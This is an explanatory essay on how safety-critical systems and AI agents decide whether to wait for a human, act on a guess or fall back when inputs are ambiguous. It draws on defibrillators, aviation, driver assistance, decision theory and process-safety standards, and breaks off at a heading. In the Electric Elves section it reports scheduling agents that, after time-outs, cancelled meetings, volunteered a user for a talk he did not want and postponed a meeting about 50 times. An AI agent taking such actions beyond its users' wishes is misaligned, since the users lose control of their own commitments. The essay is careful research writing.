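# Acting on Ambiguous Inputs in Safety-Critical Systems When Nobody Can Be Asked in Time

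## The choice between waiting for an answer and acting on a guess

A safety-critical system is a machine or program whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls or the controller of a boiler. These systems sometimes receive a reading or command that may be wrong and have only seconds to respond. If the system can't check with a person in time, it has to wait anyway, act on its best guess, or switch to a state that is tolerable whether the input is right or wrong. Engineers in aviation, medicine and industrial control have worked on this choice for decades. It now also arises in driverless vehicles and in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's instruction.

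One example is the wearable defibrillator, a vest worn under the clothes by people with a temporary risk of sudden cardiac arrest, such as in the weeks after a heart attack. Electrodes pick up the heart's electrical signal, and a monitor checks it for very fast rhythms that can stop the heart from pumping blood. When the monitor detects one, it vibrates, sounds a siren and plays a voice prompt to press the response buttons. Holding the buttons down prevents a shock. Otherwise, the device warns bystanders away and delivers one 25 to 60 seconds after detection, according to ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, the maker's sheet for emergency crews. Only the patient should touch the buttons, because they are a test of consciousness.

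The heart signal read by a wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is an ambiguous input, meaning a sensor reading, command or silence that fits two or more states of the world, or two or more intentions, that call for different actions. A fast, jagged trace may come from a failing heart, a badly seated electrode, or a real but tolerable rhythm in someone who is sitting up and talking. Matteucci, Bonanni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at Transient Risk of Sudden Cardiac Death* that the device's buttons guard against both harmless explanations. The wearer has to press two buttons at once, one on each side of the monitor, and keep holding them. Pressing them is a clarification, an answer from a person that settles which reading of the input is right. Reek, Burri and colleagues explain in *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* that the detection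 program also adds button use to a weighted score, along with heart rate and the signal's shape and quality.

The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Nobody knows its exact length for a given patient, so the designers of a wearable defibrillator set a deadline that should fall inside it. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026) gives the default settings as a shock after 60 seconds for rhythms of at least 150 beats per minute, and after 25 seconds for rhythms of at least 200, which the body tolerates less well.

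The device can go wrong in two ways. It can take an unneeded action, which here means shocking a conscious person. Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021) note in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* that such a shock is often painful and traumatic. The device can also miss a needed action, in which case the patient may die. Because a missed arrest is so much worse than an unneeded shock, a designer will accept many unneeded alarms, and perhaps a few unneeded shocks, to avoid missing one arrest. Harm or lost value also builds up while the decision is still open.

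### Readings, commands and silences

The vest often gets doubtful sensor readings. Among 2,996 Swiss recordings of 30 seconds or more, Kovacs and colleagues found artefacts in 91 percent and a dangerous rhythm in 3.7 percent. Where there is room for several sensors, engineers often use voting, in which the system acts only when a set number of redundant sensors or channels agree (two out of three, for example, written 2oo3).

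A human command can arrive clearly and still may not be what the person wants. In 1992 the pilot of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The selector was in a different mode, so the flight computer applied the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much faster descent than the crew intended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The number itself did not look like an error. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, discusses this crash alongside the loss of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, where the inputs did contradict each other. The pilot applied full thrust in response to a terrain warning while the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still out. A pilot would hardly want both at once, and Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash.

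Some systems guard against dangerous commands at the controls. Hard protection blocks a person's input, while soft protection resists it but lets the person override the resistance. For AI agents, the usual difficulty is an underspecified instruction, a request that leaves out a goal, target or limit the agent needs to carry it out correctly.

Silence becomes an input whenever a system has asked a question or expects regular signs of activity. A vest wearer who does not press the buttons may be unconscious, but may also be confused or fumbling under a coat. Ringquist and colleagues, two of whom work for the vest's maker, reviewed 676 patients whom the vest had correctly shocked. Loss of consciousness was recorded for 50 percent of those with rhythms above 170 beats per minute and 30 percent of those with slower ones. If those records are even roughly complete, a missing response did not reliably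 show that the patient had passed out, although the shock was still the right treatment.

Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, describes a motorway driver who is using lane-keeping support and stops making small steering corrections. The driver may have decided to leave the steering to the car or may be falling asleep, and the steering data look the same in both cases.

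### Why no answer comes

Often there is too little time to wait for an answer. Inagaki reports that the collision-avoidance system in airliners issues its instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that pilots should respond within 5 seconds. The most urgent terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a potential impact. A car's collision warning may leave only a few seconds, so the driver can react by reflex but hardly has time to ask a question.

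Sometimes the person who should answer is incapacitated. ZOLL's *Clinical Update*, a case the maker chose to publish, describes a man wearing a defibrillator vest whose heart began racing at 204 beats per minute five days after he left hospital. While conscious, he held off the shock for some time by pressing the vest's buttons. When he passed out, the vest delivered a shock that ended the rhythm. The prompt required no medical judgement from him, because the vest only needed to detect whether he could press the buttons. Few other systems can count on a question for which the ability to respond is all the information needed.

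A broken link prevents people from replying even when they are able and willing. Operators of machines under the sea and in space have long dealt with delayed signals, and a delay longer than the time available to act is as bad as having no link. Remote assistance, in which people answer an automated vehicle's questions without driving it, also depends on a working link. If the vehicle receives no answer, the connection may have failed or the helper may still be thinking.

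Some systems produce more questions than the available people can answer. Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026) studied smartwatches that detect cardiac arrest and call an ambulance in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*. One published detection method, accurate by ordinary standards, would raise 526 false alarms per wearer per year. With 100,000 wearers, that would be about 144,000 false alarms a day, too many for any emergency service to check by telephone.

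### What the system can do instead

The system can act immediately on the most likely interpretation of the input. This is the natural choice when it must act before any human could reply, but it may take unnecessary actions as a result.

The vest can wait for an answer, and waiting has some value even if nobody answers, because more data arrive. The vest's designers wanted to shock only rhythms that lasted at least 30 seconds, according to Reek and colleagues, so they made the alarm sequence at least that long. The program checks the heart signal throughout, and the sequence stops if the heart rate drops below the threshold and stays there.

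Asking with a deadline combines waiting for an answer with acting on a guess. The system announces an action, then carries it out unless a person cancels it within a limited time, called the veto window. Hup and colleagues measured how long this window needs to be for a smartwatch. Each of the 25 volunteers in their analysis wore a watch for one day, and the watches raised 416 alarms in total at unpredictable moments. The median time to cancel was just under 3 seconds. They estimated that wearers would cancel 98.3 percent of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6 percent within 20, but only 89.4 percent of sound-only alarms within 10 seconds.

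With the vibrating version, each wearer's 526 false alarms a year would lead to about nine false calls with a 10-second window and two with a 20-second window. The longer window would also delay help by ten seconds. If each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 6 percent, as an earlier study cited in the paper found, roughly 1 percent of the people who would otherwise have lived would die. The volunteers were awake, knew that alarms would come and could earn a small bonus for speed, so the figures are probably too favourable for ordinary life and do not cover sleep.

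A system can also take a small action that gives it more time to get an answer. A car that brakes gently while it warns its driver will reach the obstacle later and more slowly, if it reaches it at all. Waiting without such an action only uses up the time available. In the data of Ringquist and colleagues, the median fast rhythm lasted 33 seconds before the shock when the patient left the buttons alone and 83 seconds when the patient used them. The extra 50 seconds gave a conscious patient more say but did not help the heart hold out longer.

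Another option is a fallback state, such as stopped, level or shut down, which the designers prepare in advance and the system enters when it cannot resolve an ambiguous input. How good the fallback is depends mostly on physics. If a boiler's controller closes the fuel valve, the fire goes out and the operators can take hours to find out which gauge was wrong, though they lose steam and perhaps a day's production. A train can usually stop. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling, but shutting it down removes most of the danger.

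An aircraft in flight cannot stop, because it needs airspeed to stay up, and cutting the engines would only leave less time to act. Its closest fallback is steady, level flight, which normally depends on some of the sensors that may be in doubt. During take-off, the aircraft has a fallback only until it reaches a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails, the standard rule in Inagaki is to brake below V1 and to continue the take-off once the aircraft has reached it, so the fallback can disappear within a second. The defibrillator never has a fallback. Withholding the shock is also a guess, since it is right for an artefact but can be fatal in a real arrest.

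Finally, the system can hand control back to a person. Engineers call any transfer of a decision between person and machine "trading of authority", and describe it as machine-initiated when the machine decides when it happens. A handover helps only if someone takes over. Inagaki imagines a lane-keeping system that announces it will switch off in 10 seconds unless the driver steers more actively. A driver who misses the message learns that the system is off only when the car goes straight at the next bend.

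### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe these arrangements with a ten-level scale that originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version below includes level 6.5, which Inagaki and two colleagues added in 1997.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
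| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out straight away |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to report |
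| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

For ambiguous inputs, the important step is between levels 5 and 6. If nobody answers, a level 5 system does not act, while a level 6 system, such as the vest, goes ahead.

Inagaki illustrates the upper levels with a car whose sensors detect that the vehicle in front is braking hard. At level 4 the car tells the driver to brake. At level 6 it also brakes by itself if the driver is slow to react. At level 6.5 it brakes and tells the driver as it does so, and at level 7 it brakes and tells the driver afterwards. Levels 6.5 and 7 are for emergencies that don't allow even the little time that levels 4 and 6 require. The driver cannot veto the braking at level 6.5, but the announcement is meant to reduce automation surprises, moments when people cannot tell what a machine is doing or why.

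People disagree about whether a machine should ever go above level 5. One school in aviation holds that the human must always keep final authority, which rules out level 6 and above. Inagaki accepts one practical argument for this view. Computers fail and sensors give misleading readings, so a person who gives a machine authority must keep watching it, which adds work. But if the person must decide every handover, someone who is already overloaded has to judge whether they are overloaded and which task to give up. Inagaki concludes that authority should shift between person and machine depending on the situation. It is difficult to see an alternative when the vest wearer is unconscious, but the case is much less clear for a pilot who is alert and may know something the sensors have not detected.

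Decision theory can identify the best response once someone supplies the probability and value of each outcome. Safety standards record what engineers have agreed to require. Accident investigations and case reports show how a choice went wrong, but not how often the same choice goes right. Clinical trials can test whether a device that acts by itself improves outcomes, and simulator experiments measure how quickly and how well people answer. Field records give the number of successes and errors in real use, and tests of AI agents show whether software asks when an instruction is incomplete.

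## What decision theory says about how long to wait and when to override

Decision theory compares possible responses by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a machine with an ambiguous input, this gives a threshold for acting, a deadline for waiting, and a way to compare warning a person with overriding them.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

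*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out a simple version for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to enter meetings in the calendar. LookOut could not be sure that the user wanted this, so a text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that they did.

The program can act or do nothing, and the user may or may not want action, which makes four outcomes. Each has a utility u:

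Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

These are two straight lines when plotted against p, and they cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. The program should act when p is above p* and do nothing when it is below.

The probability at which a machine should act can be low. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed action has a loss of 100, an unneeded action has a loss of 10, and a correct choice has no loss. If p is the probability that action is needed, acting has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p) and doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 × p. These are equal at p = 10/110, or about 9 percent, so the machine should act above that threshold even when the action is probably unneeded. The designers of the defibrillator vest accept many false alarms for the same reason.

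Asking adds a third line to the graph. It usually does less harm than an unneeded action, but when action is needed, asking is worse than acting immediately. Suppose the loss from asking is 3 when no action is needed, because the question interrupts someone, and 15 when action is needed, because it causes a delay. With the losses above, the machine should do nothing if the probability that action is needed is below 3.4 percent, ask if it is between 3.4 and 32 percent, and act if it is higher.

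If the loss from the delay is 60 instead of 15, asking is best only between 7 and 10.4 percent. At a loss of 70, asking is never best, and the machine should either act or do nothing. So when time is short, asking can be the wrong choice even if the person would give a perfect answer.

Horvitz notes that these utilities change with the situation. The threshold for acting is lower when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help does more harm, and higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm. He also recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when uncertainty is high. For example, when LookOut could not reliably identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

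If nobody answered LookOut's question, it waited for a time that depended on the estimated p, and then an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut treated silence as a no, whereas the vest treats it as a reason to go ahead. Both can be right, because a user who ignores an offer of calendar help probably does not want it, which lowers p, while a vest wearer who ignores a siren is more likely to be unconscious, which raises it.

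### The Electric Elves

Horvitz's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a question, regardless of how long the answer takes. A research group at the University of Southern California found in 2000 that response time matters a great deal. Its Electric Elves project gave each member a software agent that rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. The agents most often had to decide whether a user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but might not be at a screen to answer.

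*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a failure in the first agents, which learned from their users' past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once an agent had asked, it waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out, so that an agent acted by itself if it had no answer after five minutes.

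This was better on average but led to some bad failures. When a time-out forced Pynadath's agent to choose, it cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. After another time-out, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from earlier examples. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

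Five minutes was a poor deadline partly because reply times varied widely. Users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If reply times follow the exponential distribution that Scerri and colleagues use, 63 percent of workstation users would have answered before the time-out, but only 8 percent of handheld users would have, so the agent would almost always have decided without them.

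### A model of waiting

Scerri and colleagues responded with a model that has four parts. Decision quality, EQ, is the expected value of a decision by a given person or machine, taking into account the harm from possible mistakes. The response-time distribution, P(t), gives the probability of an answer at each moment. The wait cost, W(t), is the harm done by leaving the decision open until time t. It never decreases, and it stops rising at a final deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. The fourth part, D, is an action that gains time but has a downside of its own, such as postponing the meeting.

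They write A for a decision by the machine and H for handing the decision to a human. Acting at once has the expected utility

EU(A) = EQ(machine, 0) − W(0)

If the machine asks and waits for as long as it takes, every possible answer time counts in proportion to its probability:

EU(H) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of P(t) × [EQ(person, t) − W(t)] dt

The third policy, HA, is to ask, wait until a deadline T, and then act:

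EU(HA) = ∫ from 0 to T of P(t) × [EQ(person, t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [EQ(machine, T) − W(T)]

The first term covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest. The vest's veto window is a policy of this kind.

### Finding the best deadline

An example with invented numbers shows how to choose T. Suppose the expected loss is 20 if the machine decides and 2 if the person does, so an answer reduces the expected loss by 18. Suppose also that the response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, so a person who has not yet answered will do so at a constant rate of 0.05 per second, however long the machine has already waited.

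Waiting a little longer gains 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 per second on average, so the machine should keep waiting as long as W, the loss from waiting, grows by less than 0.9 per second. Calculus gives the same rule. The slope of the expected loss at deadline T is the probability of no answer by T multiplied by (W′(T) − 0.9), where W′(T) is the growth rate of W at T. The expected loss therefore falls while W grows by less than 0.9 per second and rises once W grows faster.

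If the loss from waiting grows at a constant rate, the machine should either act at once or wait indefinitely, never set a deadline in between. At a growth rate of 0.5 per second, waiting is worthwhile at the start, and after ten seconds without an answer the machine faces the same choice as before, so it should keep waiting. Its average loss is 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12, compared with 20 for acting at once. At 1.2 per second, the average loss from waiting indefinitely would be 26, so the machine should act at once. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, a machine that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

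A deadline makes sense when something changes during the wait. In many emergencies, each additional second of waiting does more harm than the last. If the total harm from waiting t seconds is W = 0.03t², it grows at 0.06t per second, which reaches 0.9 per second after 15 seconds.

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 20.0 |
| Ask, then act after 5 seconds | 16.7 |
| Ask, then act after 10 seconds | 15.1 |
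| Ask, then act after 15 seconds | 14.7 |
| Ask, then act after 20 seconds | 15.0 |
| Ask, then act after 30 seconds | 16.6 |
| Ask, then act after 60 seconds | 22.1 |
| Wait indefinitely | 26.0 |

The person answers within 15 seconds in 53 percent of cases. Any deadline between 10 and 20 seconds does almost as well as the best one, which is useful because nobody knows these quantities exactly. But a 60-second deadline is far enough off to be worse than never asking.

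### What silence changes

If response times are modelled with an exponential distribution, the chance of getting an answer in the next minute is the same however long the person has already been silent. In practice, the longer a person stays silent, the more likely it is that they are absent, unconscious or cut off.

Suppose the example is unchanged except that there is a 30 percent chance from the start that nobody is there. The probability that someone is there falls from 70 percent to 60 percent after 9 seconds of silence and 46 percent after 20, and the expected gain from waiting falls in proportion. With W = 0.03t², the best deadline drops from 15 seconds to about 9. If W instead grows at a constant 0.5 per second, the machine should give up after about 12 seconds, whereas before it should have waited indefinitely.

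The chance of an answer rises at the start of the wait, because people need time to notice a question and reach for a button. This typically took about 3 seconds in the smartwatch study by Hup and colleagues. The response rate in the first half-second is practically zero, so a rule based only on the chance of an answer in the next moment would make the machine give up before anyone could reply. A designer has to use measured response times to calculate the expected loss for each possible deadline, then pick the deadline with the lowest loss.

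### Buying time

The action D makes a given delay less harmful. A car that brakes gently while it warns the driver is an example. In the model, D moves the machine back along the wait-cost curve by v seconds and has a price of its own. If the machine takes this action at time s, the total cost of waiting until a later time t is

W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + price of D

The first term is the harm done before the action and the bracket is the harm done since.

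In the 15-second example, suppose the machine can use D to set the curve back by 10 seconds after waiting for 10 seconds. The best deadline for an answer then moves to 25 seconds, and the expected loss falls from 14.7 to 11.8, not counting any loss D itself causes. The machine uses D only in the 61 percent of cases in which nobody has answered within the first 10 seconds, so D is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than about 4.6 each time the machine uses it.

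Scerri and colleagues find that extra time to wait for an answer is most useful when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely. It makes little difference if the person is about to answer anyway or has gone home.

The revised agents planned whole sequences of asking, delaying and deciding, and used a Markov decision process to calculate their expected utilities. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once had an expected utility of 14.8, compared with 41.9 for asking with a deadline and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking with a deadline had an expected utility of 14.6, no better than deciding at once, and adding a postponement lowered it to 7.7.

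The researchers also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, and the agents asked most often when it was intermediate. An agent could decide alone when the penalty was low, because mistakes also did little harm. When the penalty was very high, the agent could not risk getting no reply, so it decided alone even though its decision was poor.

Ten people used the system heavily over seven months, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised agents never repeated the serious mistakes. This evidence is modest because the users came from the researchers' own group and there was no control group. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

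### People who are only sometimes available

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends the earlier work to the case where a person oversees several systems and may be unreachable for a while and then return. Each AI agent in the model lacks one piece of information. In every period, an agent can either search existing records for it or do work that does not depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available in each period with probability a, so the expected wait for an answer is 1/a periods.

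An agent with no other work left should keep searching while its question is pending and the person is away, provided that

q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the penalty for using the person's time to answer, w is the penalty for each period of delay, and c is the penalty for each search. Each failed search lowers q because the answer is then less likely to be in the records. In one of the paper's examples, a person is available half the time, and the agent should give up after five failed searches. The same formula gives seven if the person is available only a tenth of the time.

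An agent that still has useful work to do should often ask sooner than one that has none, because the answer can arrive while it works and less time is lost waiting. Wang and colleagues also show that letting an agent withdraw a question when it finds the answer itself can make asking early worthwhile. The defibrillator vest similarly stops its alarm when the heart recovers.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how questions compete for the person's time cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three simple rules. Always asking and never searching cost 6 percent more than the optimum when the person was always available, and 60 percent more when the person was available a quarter of the time. Mistaken estimates of availability raised costs little on average, but in individual cases raised them to as much as 10 percent above the optimum.

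In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent cannot act on a guess, a limitation they acknowledge. Each period of delay also carries the same penalty, and an answer never arrives too late to be useful. The model therefore shows how to use the time before an answer arrives, but not when a safety-critical system should stop waiting and act.

### Warning a person or overriding them

In some situations a person is present and in control but appears to be making a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare what a car can do in two such cases. In case alpha, the driver fails to take a needed action when the vehicle in front brakes hard. In case beta, the driver is starting a wrong action, a lane change while a faster car approaches from behind.

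For case alpha, the car first checks whether the traffic situation is dangerous and then whether the driver is already braking. It responds only if it detects both a danger and a lack of braking. If the two checks fail independently, the probability that a warning prevents the accident is

P(danger detected) × P(lack of braking detected) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking needs no response from the driver, so the third factor drops out. That factor is at most 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and more if any driver fails to respond.

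In case beta the car makes the checks in the opposite order. It first detects that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. The probability that a warning prevents the accident is

P(intention detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver gives up the manoeuvre)

Soft protection here means a stiffer steering wheel, so the last factor is the probability that the driver gives up when they feel the resistance. This factor does not apply to hard protection.

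The table uses invented probabilities. The car detects danger (probability 0.95), a lack of braking (0.99) and an intention to change lanes (0.85). Drivers respond correctly to 70 percent of warnings and yield to soft protection 85 percent of the time.

| Response by the car | Needed action missing | Wrong action under way |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.66 | 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.57 |
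| Soft protection | Does not apply | 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.69 |
| Automatic braking or hard protection | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |

These results cover only situations that really are dangerous. When the car wrongly detects a danger, a false warning is as likely as a false action, but the warning is annoying, while false automatic braking may cause a rear-end collision. If the car mistakes a safe lane change for a dangerous one, hard protection prevents the driver from making it, and soft protection only makes it harder.

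Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a machine could reduce false detections by collecting more data and deciding at the last possible moment. Waiting that long favours automatic braking over a warning, because the brakes don't need the time a driver takes to understand and respond. Clinical trials of implanted defibrillators have tested a similar delay before treatment.

### Why most activations can be unneeded

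The formulas also leave out how often danger occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car checks for danger at regular intervals and danger is present at one in 100,000 of these checks. The detector recognises danger 95% of the time when it is present, and falsely detects it in 0.1% of checks when it is not.

In 100,000 moments, the car will make on average 0.95 correct detections and about 100 false ones, so only 0.94 percent of its activations are justified. For half of them to be justified, the false detection rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of its assumed value. A detector that looks excellent in a laboratory test with equal numbers of safe and dangerous scenes can therefore be wrong almost every time it activates on the road.

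Under Horvitz's rule, even a 0.94 percent chance of real danger justifies action if failing to act on a real danger is more than about 105 times as bad as acting unnecessarily. A collision at speed may well be that much worse than a brief touch of the brakes in light traffic, but perhaps not if another car is following closely. A machine can also respond to weak evidence with a mild action, such as a warning or gentle braking, and save full braking for stronger evidence.

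Voting can greatly reduce false activations. If two detectors of this quality must agree, and their errors are independent, they will both detect a real danger with probability 0.90 and both report a false one only once in a million safe moments. About 90 percent of activations would then be justified. But if the second detector repeats one in ten of the first's false detections, perhaps because low sun shines into both cameras, the share drops to about 8 percent.

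### Who has the authority

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated trading of authority may be indispensable for safety. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Their mathematics supports the narrower claim that acting prevents more accidents once danger is present. Whether acting is better overall depends on how often danger occurs and how much harm false activations do.

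Overriding a driver is easier to justify when the driver has done nothing than when the driver is doing something else. A driver who is not braking has probably missed the danger, and automatic braking seldom conflicts with anything the driver wants. But a driver who is changing lanes has made a choice and may have seen something the sensors missed. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept being prevented from changing lanes. Soft protection is a reasonable compromise because a driver who feels strongly enough to push against it can still override it.

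In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat authority as a strict limit rather than a factor to weigh against others. An agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act, but only in ways that a record of verified permissions allows, and it cannot infer permission from a person's behaviour. On this view, silence during a veto window gives the machine no new authority, so somebody must have agreed to the arrangement beforehand. A patient can do that when a doctor prescribes the vest, but a driver who has never heard of a car's lane-change protection has hardly agreed to it.

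### What the models take as known

The waiting model and the override model both need probabilities that are hard to obtain. Two recent projects estimate these probabilities instead of assuming them. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model assign a probability to each thing a user might mean. The method then simulates the possible answers to a question and updates the probabilities after each one, which shows whether the question is worth asking. The result can be no better than the language model's estimates.

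*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns from experience to predict how well it will do alone and with help. Its predictions allow for a human operator who may lack expertise. A robot exploring a building can practise on many ordinary difficulties, but designers of an emergency system have far fewer real cases to learn from, and simulated ones may not include the failure that matters.

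A second weak point is that Inagaki and Sheridan assume the car's errors in reading the traffic are independent of its errors in reading the driver. Their formula for case alpha also uses a single detection rate for danger, whether or not the driver has seen it. But fog can hide a braking vehicle from both the driver and the camera. If so, the car will perform worst in the situations where the driver needs it, and the table's figure of 0.94 will be too high.

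Automatic braking may also change drivers' habits. Inagaki (2011) reports in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that Japanese regulators feared drivers would stop paying attention if cars prevented every collision. Manufacturers therefore designed emergency braking to make collisions less severe instead of avoiding them. With the invented numbers above, accidents follow 34 percent of dangerous lapses with a warning and 6 percent with automatic braking, so lapses would have to become nearly six times as common to cancel the benefit of automatic braking. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking, because it works for only a few seconds, which gives them no free time to use, and they could not step in if it failed.

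Finally, the waiting model requires a known final deadline and a known loss from waiting at each moment before it. Often the only information available is that disaster could come at any moment. A rule is still possible if someone can estimate that risk. In the earlier example, suppose a disaster during the wait causes a loss of 200, instead of the 20 expected from the machine's own decision, and waiting causes no other loss. Each second of waiting then brings an expected gain of 0.9 from a possible answer and an expected loss of 180 times the chance of disaster in that second. These are equal when the chance is 0.5 percent per second. The machine should wait if the chance is lower and act at once if it is higher. The designer therefore has to be able to tell a risk of 0.2 percent from one of 1 percent, because they call for opposite policies.

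A good fallback state makes the choice much less sensitive to such estimates. Suppose the machine in the 15-second example could enter a fallback with an expected loss of 5. An answer would then be worth 3 instead of 18, and the best deadline would fall to 2.5 seconds. Waiting that long would lower the expected loss by only 0.2, so the machine could enter the fallback immediately and ask afterwards.

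## What safety standards require when time is short

Few design teams can estimate all these probabilities and losses for every hazard, so most rely on standards, some legally binding and others voluntary. Standards record the judgement of experienced people, often formed after accidents, but that judgement may not have been tested. For example, a committee can agree on a figure of ten seconds without anyone having tested five or twenty.

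### Automating what a person cannot do in time

Designers of chemical plants and refineries start by comparing the time an operator needs with the time available. The process safety time is the interval between a failure, such as a valve sticking open, and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes, such as a tank overflowing. Part of that interval passes before a sensor detects the problem, and part passes while the plant responds to the operator's action. The operator has only the remainder. If that is too short to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, the designers automate the shutdown or other protective action, known as a trip. The main international standard for these automated systems is IEC 61511.

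Suppose a tank would overflow 20 minutes after its inlet valve sticks. The high-level alarm sounds after 12 minutes and a backup valve takes 1 minute to close, which leaves the operator 7 minutes. If the operator needs 10, the designers can automate the trip or lower the alarm level so that it sounds earlier. A lower level will cause more false alarms, because ordinary changes in the tank will reach it more often. When only about 10 seconds are available, however, relying on an operator is impractical and the plant needs an automatic function, according to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*.

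When there is enough time, a person can be part of the protection. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, classifies an alarm plus an operator's response by how much it reduces risk. The combination counts as a low-integrity function if it cuts risk by a factor of up to 10. If a company claims a larger reduction, the alarm counts as a full safety instrumented system, for which the regulator refers to IEC 61511.

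The factor of 10 fits the reliability that regulators are willing to assume for operators. In separate guidance, HSE says operator action typically fails on 1 in 10 demands, and at best on 1 in 100. If the tank's valve sticks once every 10 years, a typical operator reduces overflows to one every 100 years. An automatic trip that fails on 1 in 100 demands reduces them to one every 1,000 years on its own. Together, the operator and the trip reduce them to one every 10,000 years, but only if they fail independently. If the alarm and the trip share a level sensor that sticks, both will miss the overflow.

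Designers can also be too optimistic about how operators will respond. White argues in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* that a disproportionate share of process accidents involved a required action that came too late or did not happen as planned. White wants companies to define the required action and the time allowed for it.

Automatic trips can become too slow as well. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden points out that valves and temperature probes respond more slowly as deposits build up on them, and that the slowing may accelerate. If the process safety time is 10 seconds, a trip that takes 8 seconds when new is too slow once its response time has grown by 30 percent. Dearden requires the trip to still be fast enough at the end of its service period.

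Nuclear regulators allow operators much more time. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, in its *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors* (2020), expects automatic or passive systems to perform the safety functions for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. A plant may rely on operators sooner if its owner justifies it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the time available with the time operators need. Its *Standard Review Plan* covers cases such as operators taking over when a software fault disables a digital protection system. Reviewers look more closely when the margin between the two times is less than about 30 minutes. If a crew has 45 minutes and needs 20, the case gets the closer review because the margin is only 25 minutes, even though the crew has more than twice the time it needs.

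The best-known figures behind such rules are estimates that relied heavily on expert judgement, because serious reactor accidents were too rare to provide enough data. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) puts the chance that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event at about 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 and 1 in 1,000 after 30. The 30-minute convention is a cautious choice, and it is practical for reactors because automatic shutdown and cooling are usually acceptable even when they prove unnecessary.

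Comparing the time available with the time a person needs to respond shows whether the person can act soon enough, but not whether the automatic trip will be right. A trip connected to one faulty sensor will shut down a healthy plant.

### Voting among sensors

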